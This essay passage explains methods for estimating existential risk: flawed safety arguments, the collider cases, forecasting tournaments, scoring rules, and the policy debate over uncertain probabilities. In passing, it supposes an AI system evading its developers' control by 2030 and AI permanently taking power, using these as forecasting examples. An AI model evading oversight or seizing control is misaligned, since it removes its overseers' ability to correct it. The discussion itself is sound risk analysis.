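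- Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation.

These rates need careful interpretation, because most mistakes don't overturn a conclusion. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. If every such slip counted as a flaw, $P(\neg A)$ would be high, but $P(X \mid \neg A)$ would be low, because a safety argument with a misprinted decimal is usually still a good argument. Anyone who uses the formula has to use the same meaning of "flawed" for both probabilities.

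### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. In 1999 a team of physicists estimated that the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They estimated how often cosmic rays would produce dangerous particles in space, how many of these would end up in stars, and how many exploding stars astronomers should then see.

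The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 per cent. Even one such step would make the chance of a flawed argument much larger than the risk the physicists had claimed.

The American collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored survival bias. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw that experts had missed. The example looks weaker now that Thomas has argued that survival does count as evidence of safety. But Tegmark and Bostrom's own correction also suggests that experts can miss flaws in a safety case, because it relied on a ratio that was a hundred times too high by Kent's most cautious reading.

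For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, most of the concern was about black holes. The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for its safety in 2008, and each later one is needed only if the earlier ones fail:

- Several different physical theories imply that a black hole of this kind would decay almost at once.
- If it didn't decay, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have been making charged black holes for billions of years, and the Earth would have stopped some of them, yet it is still here.
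- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they might grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. If they grew quickly, those made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers can see have survived for much longer than that.

Relying on several arguments is much safer than relying on one if their flaws are independent. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake, such as a false assumption about gravity, that would undermine all three. The chance that they all fail is then at least 1 in 1,000, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption won't bring it below that.

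Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that analysts look for different theories that lead to the same result. They also suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the teams criticising each other's work over several rounds. They think these methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

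Ord and colleagues praised the CERN safety arguments but did not think these settled the matter. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so to keep expected deaths to at most 1,000, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues saw no good reason to be so confident of that, though a physicist could reply that they gave no good reason for a higher figure either.

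The collider's safe operation since then doesn't settle the dispute. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 each year, an unacceptable risk, the chance of fifteen safe years would be more than 98 per cent.

### Guessing the risk if the argument fails

The physicist's reply applies to the whole method. Researchers can estimate $P(\neg A)$ roughly from past mistakes, but they have no record of what happens when arguments about the end of the world turn out to be wrong, so $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the table, the claimed risk stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 0.1 per cent.

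| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 in their own example and so got an overall risk of one in a million. Nothing in the formula favours that row over the others, so it cannot tell anyone how large the risk is. But it does set a condition for trusting the report, because the second term alone is a lower bound:

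$$P(X) \ge P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

If the report's argument has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed, the overall risk can be close to one in a billion only if the risk given a flaw is well below one in a million. Anyone who accepts the report's figure therefore has to believe that the experiment would be extremely safe even if the argument were flawed. The report can't support that belief, so they need another reason for it.

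Critics objected that allowing for the chance that a safety argument is wrong would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also accept that people can get very small probabilities right, as those who run lotteries do. A new physics experiment is a harder case because it creates conditions that people have not tested directly, and the main reasons for thinking it safe are often the ones in the safety report.

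This argument might also be wrong, as its authors acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that reports should be taken at face value. In their example, the overall estimate would then be 0.9 × one in a billion (the report's figure) plus 0.1 × one in a million (their original estimate), or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of their original estimate but still a hundred times the report's figure.

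The formula also shows which kind of further research would help. In the case where the risk is one in 10,000 if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is one in ten million. More precise calculations that cut the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would reduce the overall risk by only about 1 per cent. If another group instead found an independent argument for the same conclusion, with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the risk if both arguments fail were still one in 10,000, the overall risk would fall to about one in 500 million.

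## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

When there are no past cases to count and a model's inputs are guesses, researchers ask people for probabilities. This method is called expert elicitation, and its formal versions set rules for questioning experts and combining their answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes elicitation as expensive and slow but invaluable where data are scarce. Some participants suggested using skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for experts, while others doubted that forecasters would know enough about such a new and technical field. Participants also saw promise in simulating experts with language models, whose risk estimates have correlated closely with those of real experts, though a simulation that matches the experts will also reproduce their mistakes.

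Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments collect people's judgements of the evidence they already have, and add no new evidence about the danger. Their value depends on how well those people judge, which is very hard to check for existential risk.

### What "one in six" means

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate, a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His figures for particular dangers include 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

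Ord's estimate of one in six is a personal judgement. He didn't derive it from a frequency or a formula, and he warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The one-in-six estimate covers permanent collapse and tyranny as well as extinction, so it is not the chance that everyone dies. It also takes into account the efforts he expected people to make against these risks, so the danger would be greater without them.

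Ord's estimate is still a definite claim. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent disagrees with him. But a century without such a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about who was right. It has a probability of 83 per cent on Ord's estimate and 99 per cent on the other, so it would favour the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1.

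Surveys collect probability estimates from many people instead of relying on one person's. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of machines that match human abilities, assuming that people build them. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was the same in a 2017 survey.

### The tournament of 2022

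The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament went further by having 89 superforecasters and 80 experts argue about their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran it from June to October 2022. The experts included 29 specialists in AI, 14 in nuclear weapons and 15 in existential risk generally. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years.

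Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and afterwards in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

The table gives the median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from a survey of college graduates run alongside the tournament. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

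| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | – | 5% | 2% |

In percentage points, the two groups of forecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The median superforecaster thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His figures include catastrophes short of extinction, but that alone doesn't explain why he ranked the two risks in the opposite order.

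People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. These dangers have little in common technically, so the estimates may partly reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general.

The discussions changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of soon being proved wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

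In comments on the institute's announcement, participants gave more mundane reasons for the lack of agreement. One doubted that the comment threads in which they had to argue suited such complex topics. Another recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and found the other participants' notes hasty and the team too large and anonymous. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. This form of discussion failed to produce agreement, but a better one might have been more successful.

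These forecasts were made in 2022, the last of them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later estimates used different questions. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument in 2023 gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with existential consequences. That is higher than the tournament's 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100, but it includes outcomes that people would survive. Carlsmith's own estimate in November 2025 was "double-digit", but that is one person's view. In a later study, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts were again more pessimistic, with a median of 5 per cent against the superforecasters' 1 per cent.

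### Why extinction forecasts cannot be scored

Forecasters on ordinary questions get a score once the answer is known. A common one is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$B = 2(1-f_c)^2$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Over many questions, it separates good forecasters from lucky ones.

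Extinction by 2100 is a single event, and most of today's forecasters won't live to learn whether it happened. If it does happen, nobody will be left to award or collect a prize, which also undermines the incentive to be honest. If humanity survives, a forecast of 1 per cent would score 0.0002 and one of 6 per cent would score 0.0072, while a forecast of zero would get a perfect score of 0. Because forecasts are scored only in that case, a forecaster who cares only about their score should always say zero.

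Very small probabilities cause trouble even when someone can collect. Suppose that an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and a forecaster says 1 in a million. On average, this mistake costs only 0.000002 points on the Brier score. Saying 50 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent costs 0.02 points, which is 10,000 times as much. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend a logarithmic score for rare events:

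$$L = \ln(f_c)$$

Under the logarithmic score, the mistake about the rare event lowers the score by about 0.006 points and the ordinary mistake lowers it by about 0.02, so the two are at least comparable. The penalty also has no limit. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, they get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which later forecasts can never offset, whereas they could recover from the Brier score of 2 they would get for the same mistake.

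Some scholars want scores to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, because underestimating an existential risk is the worse error. Karger and his co-authors would instead give policymakers unbiased forecasts and let them decide how cautious to be, since readers would stop trusting forecasters who exaggerated on purpose.

### Scores on questions that resolve sooner

We can't score the long-range forecasts, but we can find out who is good at shorter ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

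Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
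| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were more accurate about AI, giving each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Both differences in accuracy arose because the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters.

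Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect things to go on as before do well on such questions, but an existential catastrophe is the most extreme case in which that expectation would be wrong.

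The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so we can't use their track records to decide which estimates of extinction risk to believe.

The surprises about AI are weak evidence for the experts' higher risk estimates. Faster progress makes it more likely that dangerous systems will exist by 2100, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could contain them. Superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about containment, which tests of mathematical ability don't measure.

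### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts before the outcome is known. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The organiser can then score a forecast about the year 2100 within days.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other might guess what the others will say without studying the question. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, none of them gains by changing their answer alone, so the careless answers are as stable as the careful one. But if one of the three always works carefully and the other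 two know it, they can win only by working carefully too.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster who submits $f$ after spending effort $e$ gets a benefit of

$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

The true answer is $\theta$ and the average of everyone's forecasts is $\bar f$. The weight $\alpha$ is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, $\pi$ is the size of the prize and $C(e)$ is the cost of the effort. Her best choice is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects others to say:

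$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

Suppose a forecaster can win a prize for predicting another team's answer. If she believes that everyone's information is unbiased, she expects that answer to match her own estimate, so she reports her estimate honestly. If she thinks the others are biased, she expects a different answer, and the prize gives her a reason to move away from her own view. For example, if she puts extinction from AI at 5 per cent but expects the other team to say 0.5 per cent, and she mainly wants the prize, her best answer is close to 0.5 per cent.

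Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting only people with strong records, so that participants have little reason to expect bias. They also recommend large teams, because a forecaster might otherwise ignore information that the other team lacks. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent. Recruiting people with strong records is a less convincing remedy for bias when the subject is extinction, since nobody has a record of forecasting it. An expert could reasonably believe that excellent election forecasters are all wrong about AI in the same way.

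A June 2021 experiment tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that a random draw would decide the winners. On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. The matching group was therefore about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 compared with −0.61).

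This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-range questions. To predict what a skilled panel will say about next month's oil price, forecasters do best to look up today's price and think about the market. Reciprocal scoring may not encourage the same effort on questions about extinction, because the best way to predict a panel's answer may be to remember what similar panels said last time.

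Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters in the most accurate fifth at this task put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7 per cent. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The paper suggests that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments ended up with lower estimates.

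Another explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates of extinction risk, so anyone with a high estimate who made this assumption would have predicted the others' estimates badly. The 2025 paper on the tournament found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. They could have made this mistake whether or not they were right about AI.

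### Questions that divide the two sides

Forecasters could also look for events in the next few years that would show which side is right. The tournament's own short-run questions did this poorly, because the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed closely on 45 short-run indicators. When both sides give an event the same probability, whether it happens is not evidence for either side.

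Superforecasters and experts do disagree about whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups expected that. Either outcome will be evidence about how soon such systems will arrive, but won't show how dangerous they are.

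A useful indicator must also change people's estimates of the final outcome. Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that forecasters draw conditional trees, which show how likely each early event is and how much it would change the risk. Suppose that a forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1 per cent. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will evade its developers' control by 2030, and says that this would raise her estimate to 5 per cent. Her estimate if no system does so must then be 0.56 per cent, since

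$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 0.56\% \approx 1\%$$

If she would stay at 1 per cent in that case, her answers contradict each other, and an organiser can point this out without waiting for 2030. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but they commit her in advance to changing her mind, which months of argument in the tournament rarely got participants to do.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

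A median also hides how much individuals disagree. Some superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 were between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but their estimates for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

When answers are this far apart, the combined estimate depends heavily on how they are combined. If three people say 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 1 in 10 million, their arithmetic mean is 3.4 per cent, their median is 0.1 per cent and their geometric mean is 0.02 per cent. The published confidence intervals can also mislead. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the top of the 95 per cent interval is only about twice the bottom. The interval measures uncertainty about the group's median opinion,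 so it can be narrow even when nobody in the group has a good idea of the risk.

People's answers also depend on the options they are offered. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest available answer was 1 per cent, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Someone who believed that the risk was one in a million had no way to say so. Greenberg's survey included six options below 1 per cent. Even with the same question, his two samples of more than 200 people gave very different medians, 1 per cent in one and 0.00001 per cent in the other.

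In the survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when respondents answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

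The follow-up both added examples and asked for odds, so it can't show which change made the difference. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is better. The examples may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, and a percentage scale may draw them towards numbers between 1 and 99.

Nobody knows how far this applies to the tournament's forecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement, gave a personal opinion that the forecasters were less affected, because the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor only a thousandth as large as it did for the graduates, their 1 per cent would become about 1 in 75,000.

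## Whether such uncertain probabilities should guide decisions

Governments must decide how much to spend on existential risks, even though estimates of those risks can differ by factors of a thousand or more. They could wait for better estimates, but the most rigorous methods are also the hardest to use, according to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), the review to which Baum was replying.

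Beard and his co-authors collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods of making such estimates on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it measures doubt and corrects for bias), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the result helps people choose and explain policies).

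| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure argument, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
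| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree works backwards from a failure through the events that could cause it. A Bayesian network does the same but allows for causes that depend on one another. In structured elicitation, experts typically give estimates, read each other's reasons and then give new estimates.

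The ratings are informal judgements, but they fit what researchers do. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion that had no specific model, dataset or argument behind it.

Estimates made with the same method also varied widely. Two groups used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Existential risk researchers often cite an estimate for the frequency of supervolcano eruptions that is higher than most others and that many volcanologists find pessimistic. Beard and colleagues concluded that the field keeps citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

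They also found that many researchers didn't report their uncertainty or explain their reasoning, though this would have taken little extra work. They thought the main reason was concern for reputation, since a researcher who admits doubt may seem less credible. They recommended following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which states how probable something is separately from how confident its scientists are in that judgement. They also wanted more structured elicitation, especially on AI. The 2022 tournament provided some, but its participants still disagreed.

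### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, think that governments should not base policy on any current estimate of existential risk from AI. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that wants to restrict the open release of AI models would have to justify the probability it relies on. They argue that it could do this only with past cases, a theory or a forecaster's record, and that none of these is available.

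They reject past cases because nothing in history resembles extinction by AI. Their example of a good theory concerns asteroids. Scientists can extrapolate from small impacts and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. For AI, researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs as much as a brain. Even if that estimate were right, it would not show whether people would lose control of the system.

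A good record could justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain an estimate. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except when it is below 1 per cent, which the second rounds up to 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, by at most one percentage point.

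Write $\epsilon$ for the 1 per cent floor. The gap between their average logarithmic scores is of order $\epsilon^2$, while chance moves an average of $N$ scores by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For the gap to stand out, $N$ must be of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 10^8$$

That is a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score the gap is of order $\epsilon^3$, and the number rises to about a trillion.

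These figures overstate the problem because they mix rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, which by the rule of three is enough to show that 1 per cent was too high. But this test works only if the events resolve soon, and skill at judging them might not carry over to extinction. The objection to track records therefore rests more on the lack of comparable cases than on the scoring rules.

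Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe that AI can change the world, and worry about existential risk may draw people into forecasting. These biases are plausible, but there is little evidence of how large they are. In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, though that doesn't mean they underestimated the danger.

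### Whether a decision can do without a probability

The strongest reply is that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still has to act, and its action implies a probability. Suppose that a safeguard costs $C$ and would remove a fraction $r$ of the chance $p$ of a catastrophe with loss $L$. The safeguard is worth buying if

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

A safeguard that costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 trillion loss is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 5,000. A government that compares costs with benefits and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states a probability.

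Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended such probabilities. But they argue that these estimates lack the justification a government needs before it imposes burdens on people. They hold that those who would restrict freedom must justify doing so. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk.

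A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right. A rule that every policy must be worthwhile at negligible risk would exclude the $10 billion safeguard even if the true risk were 10 per cent, unless the safeguard had other benefits. People who live with an unreduced risk haven't agreed to it either, so appealing to the burden of proof can't settle the matter without a prior view about which harms count.

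Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, scientists can estimate the danger if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Ord's one-in-six estimate already includes the precautions he expected, so even if it were exactly right, it would not show what an extra billion dollars would achieve.

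### Expected value and fat tails

The safeguard calculation uses the expected value rule, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. This requires a probability for every outcome, a common scale for their values, and a finite total. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that the total can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

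The theorem requires fat tails and strong risk aversion. A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, as with the power laws for wars and epidemics. Weitzman pointed out that uncertainty about a distribution's spread makes its tails fatter. If future warming followed a bell curve whose spread scientists knew, extreme warming would be almost impossible. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they must average over every possible spread, including very wide ones. That makes extreme warming much more probable, and updating on further data by Bayes' theorem doesn't remove the effect.

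Strong risk aversion means that each further loss hurts more than the last. Suppose that halving everyone's consumption counts as a loss of 1, halving it again adds 2, a third halving adds 4, and so on. After $k$ halvings the loss is $2^k - 1$. If $p_k$ is the probability that consumption ends up halved $k$ times, then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k p_k\,(2^k - 1)$$

The sum is finite if $p_k$ falls as fast as a bell curve, but infinite if it falls only as $1/k^3$, because $2^k$ eventually grows faster than $k^3$. The table uses $p_k = 0.01/k^3$, which makes the chance of any halving 1.2 per cent, and shows the effect of ignoring everything beyond a certain point.

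| Worst outcome included | Consumption left | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 halvings | 3% | 0.02 |
| 10 halvings | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 20 halvings | One millionth | 3.2 |
| No limit | – | Infinite |

Outcomes of 11 to 20 halvings have a combined probability of about 1 in 30,000, yet including them makes the expected loss 65 times as large. The analyst could not use past data to check whether $p_k$ has the right shape in that range.

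Everyone would be dead long before the twentieth halving, so the calculation needs a value for the loss of all human life. Weitzman capped the loss using a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. This makes the answer finite, but it depends heavily on the parameter. For existential risk, the cap depends on whether one counts only people alive now or also everyone who might live later. If the number of future people is large enough, even a tiny chance of saving them outweighs any ordinary good. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

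Weitzman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, started from the fact that nobody can measure the probability of unlikely catastrophes. Weitzman put the burden of proof on analysts who leave such catastrophes out of their expected-value calculations, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions because of them.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It assumes that losses grow without bound as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove the slightest chance of that outcome, which no society does. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The objection counts against the infinite result, but the practical difficulty remains because the three finite answers in the table still differ by a factor of 150.

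### Decisions with fewer probabilities

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under a strict precautionary rule, decision-makers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, they look for an option that does reasonably well in every scenario. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option available, and they choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

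Suppose a government worries that a nuclear war, an asteroid or a volcanic eruption could darken the sky for years. People could still produce food without sunlight, because mushrooms can grow on wood and some bacteria can live on natural gas. The government can do nothing, store a year's grain, or build pilot factories that make such food and could expand quickly. The invented figures below give total losses over 30 years in billions of dollars, including the cost of the programme.

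| Option | No disaster | One lost harvest | Years of darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Store grain | 50 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Build pilot factories | 10 | 400 | 4,000 |

The precautionary rule favours the factories because their worst outcome is a loss of 4,000. Minimax regret also favours them because their largest regret is 340, after one lost harvest, compared with 5,000 for the grain and 6,000 for doing nothing.

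The precautionary rule would still favor the factories if they cost nearly $5 trillion, however unlikely the darkness was. Minimax regret would favor grain once the factories cost about $2.3 trillion, but it also takes no account of probability. The results of both rules depend on which scenarios someone includes in the table. The precautionary rule also gives no way to choose when every option could end in extinction, as some people believe is true of both building advanced AI and going without it.

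A break-even calculation only requires the government to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold, which it may be able to do even when it can't give a precise estimate. Leaving aside the lost harvest, building the factories is better than doing nothing if the chance of years of darkness exceeds about 1 in 600 over the 30 years. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance over that period is 26 per cent, so the factories are worth building if at least one such war in 150 would darken the sky for years. Rethink Priorities puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent a year, which would raise the threshold to one war in 65.

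This result depends on the factories working, and they would need electricity, gas and transport, which a war might destroy. If they worked only one time in ten, the break-even chance of darkness would rise to about 1 in 60. But engineers can test how fast a pilot factory could expand, which they can't do with the probability of nuclear war.

The factories also make people less vulnerable whether a war, an asteroid or a volcano darkens the sky, so the government doesn't need a separate probability for each. They would do little against an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI system, so a government that bought only this kind of protection could leave larger risks unaddressed.

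Whichever rule a government uses, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kent, the physicist who challenged Tegmark and Bostrom's figures, raised this problem in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Accelerator laboratories had chosen the scientists they consulted, and those scientists had applied their own standards of acceptable risk, which might not match wider opinion.

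### Whose values and whose emergency

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, made a similar complaint about their whole field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the field's most influential work combines three uncommon moral views: that people should explore posthuman ways of living, that the best future has the largest total well-being, and that effects on the far future can matter most when choosing what to do.

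The definition of existential risk can reflect such views. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition includes a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. They would study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

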